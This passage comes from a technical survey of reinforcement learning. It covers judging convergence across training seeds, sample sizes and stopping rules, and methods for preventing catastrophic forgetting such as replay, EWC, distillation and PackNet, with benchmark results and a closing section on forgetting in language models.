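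In O'Keeffe's smaller benchmark, three of eight runs were still close to zero after 5 million steps, whereas all five runs in another group had learnt much of the task within 3 million. This suggests that some runs get stuck, although nobody extended the stalled ones to check. A small group can also be misleading, because if three in eight runs stall, a group of five will contain no stalled run about 10% of the time. O'Keeffe acknowledges that the successful five may have been a lucky draw.

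### What an average curve hides

The following scores are invented. They show the success rates, in per cent, of two sets of four runs.

| Run | 1 million steps | 2 million | 3 million | 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 1 | 22 | 41 | 58 | 80 |
| Steady 2 | 18 | 42 | 61 | 79 |
| Steady 3 | 21 | 38 | 62 | 81 |
| Steady 4 | 19 | 39 | 59 | 80 |
| **Average of steady runs** | **20** | **40** | **60** | **80** |
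| Jumping 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Jumping 2 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Jumping 3 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Jumping 4 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| **Average of jumping runs** | **20** | **40** | **60** | **80** |

Both averages rise in the same straight line, but the individual runs differ. One of the jumping runs learnt the task, lost it completely and learnt it again, and another made no progress for at least 2 million steps. The first run's collapse doesn't show in the average because two other runs jumped at about the same time.

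The steady runs agree throughout. At 2 million steps they are within 4 points of one another, even though their success rate is about to double. The jumping runs differ early and agree at the end, which seems to indicate convergence, but the last column doesn't rule out another collapse in the first run.

The shaded band around an average curve may not help either. Many papers draw a confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty in the average and shrinks as runs are added. Suppose a researcher trained 400 jumping runs and found the same proportions at 3 million steps, with a quarter at 0 and the rest at 80. The 95% confidence interval would be only about 3.4 points either side of 60, although no run scored near 60. To show variation, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains a chosen share of all possible runs, such as 90%, and doesn't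 shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows.

Averages can also suggest a cause that single runs don't support. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) averaged 12 training runs of a language model. Average accuracy levelled off as average entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are, fell to a low level. But the entropy curves differed substantially between training methods.

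The best-known warning about averages comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, they trained TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, ten times with identical settings on the running task HalfCheetah, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms, and a significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. At the time, some influential papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only their best ones.

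The exact p-value deserves little weight, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the two groups will differ greatly by chance. But the experiment showed that an average of five runs can depend heavily on the choice of seeds.

### How many seeds does a comparison need?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether method B scores higher than method A, and trains n seeds of each. If the scores have a standard deviation σ across seeds, the average for each method has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between the two averages then has a variance of 2σ²/n, and its standard error is

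$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, the researcher will accept a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured difference below the limit half the time. To detect the difference in 80% of experiments, its true size Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the limit:

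$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many seeds. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 to detect a gain of 3 and about 98 to detect a gain of 2.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models and warns that σ has to be the standard deviation between seeds, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a small test set. Following this rule, Verma withdrew an earlier claim that compressing a model's weights to four bits did not reduce its quality, because the claim rested on a single seed.

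Testing each agent for more episodes can take less compute than training more seeds. In the parking example, the measured standard deviation was 9 points with 30 test episodes per agent, so detecting a gain of 5 points would take 51 seeds per method. With 500 episodes per agent, the standard deviation would fall to about 5.6 points, and 20 seeds would be enough.

The formula assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for a few runs with two-peaked scores. For such results it makes more sense to compare the share of runs that succeed. O'Keeffe tried a training schedule that favoured the kinds of equation on which the agent was making progress. Six of eight runs then learnt the task, compared with three of five before. O'Keeffe reports that this difference is far from significant and that a proper test would need at least 20 runs per group. Even 20 would probably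 be too few. If the true success rates were 60% and 75%, the same reasoning gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.15^2} \approx 149$$

runs per group.

Choosing settings with the same few seeds adds to the problem. In the 2024 benchmark study, Patterson and colleagues trained four algorithms 250 times for every combination of task and settings. They simulated 10,000 papers by tuning and ranking the algorithms on small random samples of those runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on the Acrobot task and 22% on Mountain Car. With 30 runs, the figures were 22% and 7%.

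Checking for convergence needs far fewer runs than comparing two methods, because each run can serve as its own control. The researcher trains every run for longer and looks at its change in score. If σ_d is the standard deviation of those changes, the number of runs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Suppose the runs' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, but their gains during the extra training have a standard deviation of 2. Detecting an average gain of 2 points then takes about 8 runs, or 10 with a correction for the small sample, instead of 98 per method.

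### Rules for stopping a run

Most runs end when the computing budget runs out or when the curve looks flat. A stopping rule makes the second judgement automatic.

| Rule | The program stops training when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | A straight line through the last W test scores is nearly flat | A collapse and recovery can also give a flat line |
| Window averages | The newer half of the last W scores is no better than the older half | Same as for the slope rule |
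| Patience | W tests have passed without a new best score | One lucky score can block later improvements |

On a slowly rising curve, the slope and window rules work almost equally well. If each test score has a random error with standard deviation s, the uncertainty in the estimated gain per test is

$$\text{slope: } s\sqrt{\frac{12}{W(W^2-1)}} \qquad\qquad \text{window averages: } \frac{4s}{W^{3/2}}$$

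The parking agents' error is about 7 points, so with a window of ten tests the uncertainty is 0.77 points per test for the slope rule and 0.89 for the window rule. An agent that gains one point per test could easily look flat. With 40 tests, both uncertainties fall to about 0.1 points per test, so the length of the window matters much more than the choice of rule.

Patience is more vulnerable to luck. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in at least 28 of 30 episodes in about 4% of tests. Over 20 tests, the chance of at least one such score is about 60%. After a score of 28, the agent has to beat 93% before the program records any progress, so it could improve from 80% to 90% and still appear stuck. Averaging several tests before looking for a new best score reduces this problem.

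Töpperwien and colleagues based the length of their training phases on how long a reference run took to reach 95% of its best success rate. This avoids guessing from an unfinished curve, but the best success rate is known only after the reference run has finished, and that run could have ended on a plateau.

No rule based on one learning curve can distinguish convergence from a plateau that is longer than the rule's window. Any of the three rules could have stopped the fourth jumping run at 2 million steps, just before it learnt the task. Something similar may have happened in one of O'Keeffe's five runs on the smaller benchmark. It stopped early, at 1.95 million of 3 million steps, before it had fully learnt the equations that need a change of variables. It solved 47% of the test equations, while the other four runs averaged 87%.

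The window should therefore be longer than the longest plateau that any comparable run has escaped. Even then, it may be too short for an agent that learns skills one after another, because later plateaus can last much longer than earlier ones.

Measurements can also lag behind one another. Verma reports that the training reward of language models trailed their real ability by about 50 to 100 steps, and advises researchers to measure the lag in their own runs, wait at least that long, and base their decision on separate test problems. In one run, the training reward held steady at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

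Stopping as soon as the seeds agree is riskier still. Learning curves that rise at different speeds or fluctuate will cross now and then, and a program that checks the spread after every test will eventually stop training at one of these crossings.

### A procedure for checking convergence

Plotting every run as its own unsmoothed curve on the same axes shows sudden jumps, collapses, long flat stretches, and scores at the lowest or highest possible value. If each test covers only a few episodes, it is better to retest the saved checkpoints over several hundred before interpreting small differences.

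The next step is to compare the full distribution of scores at two or more points in training, for example after 60%, 80% and 100% of the steps, using a histogram or a row of dots. A single narrow cluster that keeps moving upwards means that the runs agree but are still learning. Two clusters that stay apart are consistent with a method that has two end points, but runs crossing from one cluster to the other suggest different learning speeds. Each run should keep its own colour across the plots, because the distribution can stay the same while runs change places within it.

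The next step is to train some of the runs for longer with exactly the same settings. If the runs form two clusters, the sample should include runs picked at random from each. Extending only the lowest-scoring runs would make progress look more likely than it is, because some of them were probably unlucky in the last test. The extension should be at least as long as the longest plateau seen so far, and preferably long enough to double the total training. But many programs reduce the learning rate to almost zero by the planned end of training, and a run that continues at that rate will look converged even if it could still learn more.

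If the extended runs stay flat, they have probably converged under the current procedure, at least for the period tested. This doesn't show what limits them. Longer training did not help the Rainbow agents that stalled in Montezuma's Revenge, so they would have looked converged by this test, yet their copies got further.

The last step is therefore to change one training condition, chosen to test the most likely cause of the plateau, while an unchanged copy of the run continues. Jia and colleagues did this with the language model Qwen3-8B. They rewarded random choices for the first 500 steps, then returned to ordinary training for another 500, and the model reached the same plateau as before. In separate runs, they divided a fixed total reward among all the correct answers to a problem, so training put less weight on problems the model could already solve. The average score on five sets of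 test problems rose from 59.9% to 66.5%, so the old plateau was not the limit of the model or its data. Some of the test sets were small, though, and the 10-point gain on AIME24 amounts to three problems out of 30.

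## Which methods prevent forgetting, and what do they cost?

When tests on old tasks or saved positions show that an agent is losing a skill, the possible remedies depend on what the researcher kept from when the agent still had it. This may be the old data, the old weights, a record of how the old policy behaved, or a part of the network that later training cannot change. Each remedy restricts how new learning can change the agent, so it can also slow that learning.

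### Keeping old data

The simplest remedy is to keep training on past experience. Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning agents in 1992, and DQN later made it standard. Both store each step as a state, action, reward and next state, and train on it more than once. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) point out that researchers had mainly used replay to learn single tasks from less data. A buffer that drops its oldest steps suits that purpose, but it won't preserve a skill the agent has stopped practising.

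CLEAR uses replay to prevent forgetting. It trains an actor-critic agent on batches that are half new experience and half old. For each old step, the buffer stores the agent's observation, action and reward, along with the action probabilities and value estimate that the network produced at the time.

CLEAR needs the stored probabilities because an older policy chose the old actions. If that policy took an action with probability 0.8 and the current policy would take it with probability 0.2, the step gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the policy update. A cap on these ratios keeps any single step from getting too much weight.

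The stored outputs also let the program penalise the network for drifting away from its earlier self. CLEAR adds two cloning terms, which apply only to old steps:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\log\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \left(V(s) - V_{\text{stored}}(s)\right)^2$$

Here μ is the stored policy and π the current one. The first term is a KL divergence, so its value depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose the stored policy chose each of two actions half the time. If the current policy takes the second action with probability 0.001, the penalty is 2.8, and at a probability of one in a million it is 6.2. With the two policies swapped, the penalty could never exceed 0.69, even if the current policy never took the second action.

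When its buffer is full, CLEAR chooses at random which experience to keep. It gives each chunk a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the chunks with the highest numbers. This technique, called reservoir sampling, gives every past frame the same chance of still being in the buffer. With room for 5 million of 900 million frames, that chance is 1 in 180. A buffer that dropped its oldest frames would hold only the last 0.6% of training.

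Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. The agent repeatedly cycled through the tasks. Each score below is the reward averaged over the whole run, including the periods when the agent was practising the other tasks.

| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
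| One network, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the cloning terms | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with old experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

Replay without cloning produced between 79% and 93% of CLEAR's gain over ordinary training, so most of the benefit came from replaying old data. The averages cover only three runs, but the gap between CLEAR and ordinary training is large on every task.

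Training on new experience matters too. CLEAR learnt a fourth task equally well whether it came early or late in the sequence. An agent that trained only on the buffer learnt the task less well the later it appeared, because the task then made up a smaller share of the stored steps.

### How a buffer can still fail

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that replay protects only what the stored experience preserves. CLEAR still worked well with a buffer of 5 million frames, forgetting only slightly more than with larger buffers. Rolnick and colleagues suspect that it forgot more because the network overfitted to the limited examples in the buffer.

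Eviction does more damage when the buffer drops its oldest steps first. In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) trained DQN agents on cycles of five tasks, with 300,000 steps on each task and a buffer of 50,000 steps. By the end of a task, the buffer held only the last sixth of that task's experience. Many rehearsal methods pick their long-term samples from the buffer at that point, so if the agent's play has got worse by then, rehearsal preserves the worse play.

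Old data in the replay buffer can also hurt performance on the current task. In a set of room-navigation tasks, DQN got worse at the first task while training on it for the second time, probably because the buffer was still full of data from the fifth task. A buffer large enough to hold a whole cycle of 1.5 million steps delayed the problem, but the agent still began to forget by the fourth cycle.

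Prioritised sampling can draw too rarely from an old task even while its data are still in the buffer. Suppose half the stored steps come from an old task with TD errors of about 0.01, and half from a new one with errors of about 0.5. If the program draws steps in proportion to their errors, the old task gets about 2% of the draws. Its value estimates can then get worse for a long time before being corrected, because the program normally updates a step's recorded error only when it draws that step.

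The stored targets may be wrong. Poole and colleagues adapted CLEAR's value cloning to DQN by penalising the squared difference between current and stored action values. The average return on the first navigation task was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for plain DQN. Some of the ten runs did well and others failed entirely, probably because runs that had learnt the task badly stored bad values and then kept training towards them.

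The researchers fixed this with three changes, which together raised the return to 0.94. They collected samples throughout training, regularly refreshed the stored values for the current task, and applied the penalty from the start instead of waiting for the first task to end. Collecting samples throughout training without the other two changes lowered the return to 0.17, although the paper's text describes that version as an improvement. Storing more samples early is evidently risky if their values aren't refreshed.

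The last limit is memory. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on the shooting game Doom, included an agent that kept all its experience. On sequences of four tasks, this agent needed 16 times as much memory as the others and took nearly twice as long to run, and the researchers left it out of the sequences of eight. Each observation was four colour images of 160 by 120 pixels, or about 230 kilobytes, so storing all 1.6 million observations in full would have taken about 370 gigabytes.

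### Protecting old weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored experience from old tasks. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) compare it to attaching a spring to each weight, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to the old task. While the network learns task B, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

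where θ_i^old is the value of weight i at the end of task A and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities on task A react to a small change in that weight. The program estimates it by averaging squared gradients over data from task A. Near a good solution, F_i also approximates how sharply the loss on task A curves upwards as the weight moves away.

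The earlier example with two states needs only two weights. They started at (1, 0), where state A had its correct value of 1. Training on state B until its value reached −1 then lowered A's value to −0.44. Now suppose the program applies EWC after learning A. For a value trained on squared errors, the Fisher information of a weight is its squared gradient, and A's gradient is (1, 0). The penalty therefore holds the first weight in place and leaves the second one free. Training on B minimises

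$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.6\,\theta_2 + 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2$$

and ends at (1, −3), where both values are correct. A penalty that treated the two weights equally would do much worse. With λ = 1 it would stop at (0.28, −0.54), where A is worth 0.28 and B is worth −0.10. The agent would have lost most of what it knew about A and made only half of the correction that B needed.

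EWC works perfectly here because A depends on a single weight. If the agent learns the states in the opposite order, it runs into the method's main simplification. B's value depends on both weights, and it stays the same if one rises while the other falls by the right amount. EWC stores one number per weight, so it can't represent such combinations. Let the weights start at (−0.8, −0.6), where B has its correct value of −1 and A is worth −0.8. The Fisher terms are 0.64 and 0.36, and training on A gives these results:

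| Penalty strength λ | Old state B (correct: −1) | New state A (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.56 |

A stronger penalty protects B only by preventing the agent from learning A, although the weights (1, −3) would satisfy both. The full Fisher matrix also records how pairs of weights interact, so it would let the agent reach (1, −3). But for a network with a million weights, that matrix has a trillion entries.

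Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, which one agent played in random order, returning to each game several times. The score for each game was capped at 1, which meant human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the agent never learnt more than one game and its total stayed below 1. With EWC it learnt several games, but its total was lower than ten separate networks, one per game, would have achieved. Other features also helped the agent, including a separate replay buffer and a few separate weights for each game.

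The researchers then checked the Fisher estimates by adding noise to a trained agent's weights. Noise in directions that were irrelevant according to the estimates should have done no harm, but it did as much harm as the kind of noise that EWC permits. The method therefore wrongly treats some weights as free to change.

Later results for EWC are mixed. On a similar sequence of Atari games, Rolnick and colleagues found that CLEAR did significantly better than EWC. On some games, even an agent with no protection earned more reward over the whole run than EWC, because it relearnt quickly. In the parking study, Nolle and colleagues found that EWC reduced PPO's forgetting but did not eliminate it, and that changing its settings made little difference.

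### Copying old behaviour

Different weights can produce the same policy, so a method can let the weights move while it holds the network's behaviour in place. Distillation does this by training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. A researcher can also add the copying to ordinary training, as a penalty on the distance from an earlier policy:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\right)\right]$$

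The old policy is usually a copy from just before the current task, as in the version *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses as a baseline. The churn penalty described earlier is similar but penalizes change over only one update, so slow drift can still add up.

The penalty's effect depends on D, the set of states in which the program compares the two policies. If these states come from the agent's current play, the penalty does little to maintain behavior in situations the agent no longer meets, which is why kickstarting did not preserve the Sokoban skill in NetHack well. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines forgetting as the change in the policy, weighted by how often the *old* policy visited each state.

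FAME divides the work between two networks. A fast learner trains on the current task by trial and error. When the task ends, a second network, the meta learner, learns to reproduce the actions the fast learner took near the end of each task so far. In the experiments with DQN, this required only 1% or 2% of each task's data, and the stored steps did not need to include rewards. The fast learner can forget earlier tasks without affecting the meta learner, because its updates don't change the meta learner's weights. At the start of each new task, the program briefly tests the meta learner, the previous fast learner and random weights, and starts from the best of them.

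FAME copies policies instead of values because rewards can differ greatly in size between tasks, while action probabilities are on the same scale in every task. If one task has a value of 100 and another a value of 1, a 10% error adds 100 to the squared error for the first task and 0.01 for the second, so a network trained to copy the values would mostly fit the first task.

Copying preserves mistakes as faithfully as skills, so it helps only if the old policy is good.

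### Giving each task its own weights

The surest protection is to stop later tasks from changing the old weights at all. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) train one network, which they call a column, on the first task and then freeze it. Each later task gets a new column that can also read the outputs of the earlier ones. In the third column, for example, each layer after the first computes

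$$\text{output} = f\left(W x_3 + U_1 x_1 + U_2 x_2\right)$$

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the outputs of the layer below in each of the three columns, and f is a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. W holds the third column's own weights, and U₁ and U₂ hold the weights of its learned connections to the two older columns. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so training on a new task cannot affect an old policy.

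The network grows with each task. Ten tasks need ten columns and, in this simple form, 45 sets of connections between them. Rusu and colleagues limit the number of connecting weights by first compressing the signals from older columns. They also found that new columns used only a fraction of their capacity, and that this fraction fell as the number of columns rose, so much of the growth may be unnecessary. Choosing a column at test time still requires knowing which task is being run.

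The old columns helped more with some new tasks than with others. Performance was measured as the area under the learning curve, with 100% for a network trained from scratch. On altered versions of Pong, two-column networks averaged 209%, and networks trained on another version of the game and then fully fine-tuned averaged 181%. On ordinary Atari games, which have less in common, the averages were 132% and 133%. The progressive networks therefore learned about as fast as fine-tuned ones or faster, and they kept the old skill, which fine-tuning would have destroyed. These figures come from the best three of 25 runs, each with its own settings.

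PackNet keeps the network at a fixed size. After each task, it selects the weights that mattered most, briefly retrains only those, freezes them and frees the rest for the next task. A list called a mask records which weights to use for each task, so PackNet requires the current task to be identified. It also requires the number of tasks in advance to divide up the weights. With equal shares, twenty tasks get 5% each.

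### Results from Continual World (2021)

Two benchmarks compare these methods directly. Continual World, by Wołczyk and colleagues, has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling a stick. The agents trained on the full sequence twice, with a million steps for each task. All used SAC with a separate output layer for each task.

Besides forgetting, the benchmark measures forward transfer, which is how much earlier tasks help with later ones. It compares the area under a task's learning curve with that of an agent trained on the task alone:

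$$\text{FT} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{alone}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{alone}}}$$

If the success rate averages 0.6 during training and would have averaged 0.5 from scratch, the forward transfer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative value means earlier training, or the method itself, slowed learning.

Adding the benchmark's forgetting score to the final success rate recovers how well the agent learnt each task in the first place:

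| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

EWC forgot almost nothing, but it learnt fewer tasks than an agent with no protection against forgetting. Replay also had a low forgetting score, mostly because it learnt so little that it had little to forget. Only PackNet both remembered its tasks and learnt them as well as the unprotected agent did. It also beat an agent trained on all the tasks at once, which reached 0.65 with rewards on a common scale.

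The failure of replay is surprising after CLEAR's results. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause. All the other methods, except one that uses old data to adjust its gradients, protected only the actor. They let the critic relearn each task from scratch because it isn't used after training. With replay, the critic had to fit every task at once. Performance also suffered when the researchers applied EWC to the critic as well as the actor.

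None of the methods made good use of the second pass. An agent that remembered everything useful should have learnt the repeated tasks faster, but forward transfer fell from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet and from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning. The first version of the robot tasks also had faults in its reward functions. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), which studies a method that gives each task its own mask, used a corrected version, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

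### Results from COOM (2023)

COOM tests similar methods on first-person images. In some sequences the goal stays the same and the textures, enemies and obstacles change. In others the goal changes too, from hunting enemies to hiding from them, for example. Agents trained for 200,000 steps on each task, with ten seeds per method. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a fully trained SAC agent. The averages below cover five sequences:

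| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.64 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| EWC | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| PackNet | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning on stored samples | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Weight penalties again prevented forgetting but hindered new learning. When Tomilin and colleagues weakened the penalties, the agents forgot more and learnt no better. Behavioural cloning nearly matched PackNet. Replaying all past experience, which had done badly in Continual World, scored 0.89 on each of the two four-task sequences where the researchers could run it, compared with 0.92 and 0.87 for PackNet. How well replay works therefore depends on the tasks and on how the agent learns its values.

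The program helped all the agents by telling them which task they were facing and giving each task its own output layer. Every method tested performed worse when the tasks shared one output layer. Preventing forgetting also can't help with tasks the agent never learns, and on the hardest sequence, where rewards were rarer, even PackNet scored only 0.20.

### Newer comparisons

In 2026, Sun and colleagues compared FAME with PackNet on the robot-arm tasks, using three random sequences of ten tasks and ten seeds. The better version of FAME reached an average success rate of 0.77 with a forgetting score of 0.02. PackNet reached 0.49 with no forgetting and a forward transfer of −0.19. PackNet may have scored lower than in 2021 because the tasks and their order were different. Sun and colleagues were also testing their own method against it. Still, the result weakens the case for treating PackNet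 as the method to beat.

In the same study, a DQN agent with a large replay buffer learnt new tasks on simplified Atari games slightly faster than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but it forgot at least as much.

Poole and colleagues found that a standard improvement to the learning algorithm can rival methods designed to prevent forgetting. On the first of their navigation tasks, Double DQN had an average return of 0.89 without any such method, compared with 0.81 for EWC and 0.69 for PackNet. Double DQN reduces the overestimation of values, which probably helped it avoid some of the collapses seen in the other agents. It still repeatedly forgot and recovered from cycle to cycle, which its high average doesn't show.

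A newer benchmark, *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026), includes continual-learning tasks for a wheeled robot and a seven-jointed arm in a simulator with more realistic physics and sensors.

### Consolidation at several timescales

Most of these methods assume that one task ends before the next begins. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studies environments that change gradually, such as a simulated robot whose mass drifts up and down. In these environments, there is no clear moment to save the old weights or start a new mask.

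Their method gives each weight a chain of slower copies. The first link, u₁, is the weight that the agent trains in the usual way. After each training step, every link moves a little towards its neighbours:

$$\text{change in } u_k = a_k\,(u_{k-1} - u_k) + b_k\,(u_{k+1} - u_k)$$

The rate a_k sets how quickly link k follows its faster neighbour, and b_k sets how quickly it follows its slower one. Both rates shrink along the chain, so later links change more slowly. The first link has only a slower neighbour, and the last has a small leak that pulls it towards zero.

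A chain of two links without the leak undoes brief disturbances but gradually absorbs lasting changes. In this example, the fast weight and the slow copy both start at 1. At every step, the fast weight moves 10% of the way towards the slow copy, and the slow copy moves 1% of the way towards the fast weight. If one bad update knocks the fast weight down to 0, it climbs back to about 0.91. If training instead holds it at 0 for 100 steps, the slow copy falls to 0.37 and the fast weight then recovers only to 0.33.

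Chua and colleagues apply the chain to successor features, which predict how often the agent will encounter particular features of the environment. Multiplying these predictions by learnt reward weights gives the usual action values. On a humanoid walking task with drifting mass, methods that favoured stability, including EWC, did better than methods that reset units or added fresh weights. Consolidating successor features worked better than consolidating action values directly.

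The best balance between stability and plasticity therefore seems to depend on how the environment changes. The robot's mass kept returning to similar values, so an agent benefits from remembering. Abrupt switches may require more plasticity. The chain also needs plain gradient descent for its consolidation updates, because an adaptive optimiser such as Adam would rescale them and reduce the differences in speed.

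### Do poor representations cause forgetting?

All these methods treat forgetting as a natural result of training a network on one thing after another. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that much of it comes from how ordinary training organises knowledge inside the network. They say a good representation encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. Ordinary gradient descent tends to produce networks that encode the same regularity in several places and entangle unrelated features.

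The graph of y = |x| is a symmetrical V. A well-organised network can compute this function as k·|x|, where a single weight k sets the slope on both sides. If the network then trains only on positive x, towards a slope of 1.2, the left side steepens too. Training the right side back to a slope of 1 restores both sides. In a tangled network, the same training distorts the left side irregularly, and restoring the right side doesn't repair it.

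Lehman and Stanley repeated such cycles many times and measured the error on the side that received no training. Networks they had built by hand in the well-organised form forgot substantially less than ordinary ones. The same was true of networks that draw pictures. The well-organised ones came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the variations they liked, and the ordinary ones had learnt to draw the same images by gradient descent. Training new networks to imitate the well-organised representations also reduced forgetting.

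This fits the inner-product rule. Updating the slope for positive x also changes the output for negative x, but the change is correct on both sides, so the overlap helps. In the two-state example, A and B have opposite values but an overlap of 0.8. With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), an update on one state would not change the other's value, and the agent could learn the two values in any order without forgetting.

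The argument has limits, some of which the researchers state. Even a well-organised network forgets if the new data break its regularity, for example if only one side of the V changes permanently, or if the new target is too far from the old one. All the experiments involve fitting functions or images. A reinforcement learning agent would also have to form its representation from data that shift with its policy, and nobody has shown that ordinary training can reliably produce well-organised representations in that setting. The forgetting in these experiments also required training on part of the data at a time, so representation and training order cause it together.

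### What each method needs

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how well they work:

| Method | Information about tasks | Extra memory | Extra computation | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with cloning (CLEAR) | None | Old experience and outputs | Training on old steps alongside new ones | Stored steps still cover the old skill |
| EWC | When the task changes | Two more numbers per weight | Estimating importance at each change | Good weights for the new task lie close to the old ones |
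| Distillation (FAME) | When the task changes | A second network and some old steps | Training the copy | The old policy is worth copying |
| Progressive networks | Which task the agent faces | A new column per task | Running the older columns too | The number of tasks stays small |
| PackNet | Which task the agent faces, and how many there will be | About 50% more parameters in Continual World | About 15% more time in Continual World | Enough free weights remain |
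| Consolidation chain | None | Several copies of the weights | A small update to every copy | Tested on gradual change |

Saving checkpoints takes fewer resources than any of these methods. A checkpoint preserves a good policy exactly, which may be enough for a researcher who only needs one good agent for one task. But it doesn't affect the network that continues to train. Restoring a checkpoint after a collapse brings back the old skill but erases whatever the agent has learnt since, and the skill may disappear again if training resumes under the same conditions.

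Saving a checkpoint for every task avoids that loss because later training cannot overwrite the stored policies. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) includes a baseline that trains a new agent from scratch for each new task, stores its policy, and reloads it when that task returns. However, the program has to recognise the task, and no task benefits from training on another. The paper's own method stores a neighbourhood of related policies for each task, and its agents transferred more of what they had learnt to later tasks than agents with a single network that kept changing.

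A checkpoint can also help the learner directly, as the old policy in a KL penalty. The researcher then has to choose the checkpoint by testing the skills that matter, because the one with the highest average return may already have lost one of those skills.

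## Does reinforcement learning make language models forget?

A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with abilities such as following instructions, writing code and recalling facts, and learning a new task can damage them. A model can also lose skills while it trains on one fixed set of problems, because learning to solve some can make it worse at others. Researchers have tested these two effects separately and disagree mainly about the damage from new tasks.

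### Older abilities after a new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained a language model with three billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

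Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can both learn more while forgetting more, depending on settings such as the learning rate. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on older tasks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp drop in the older scores. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

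Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over questions x from the new task:

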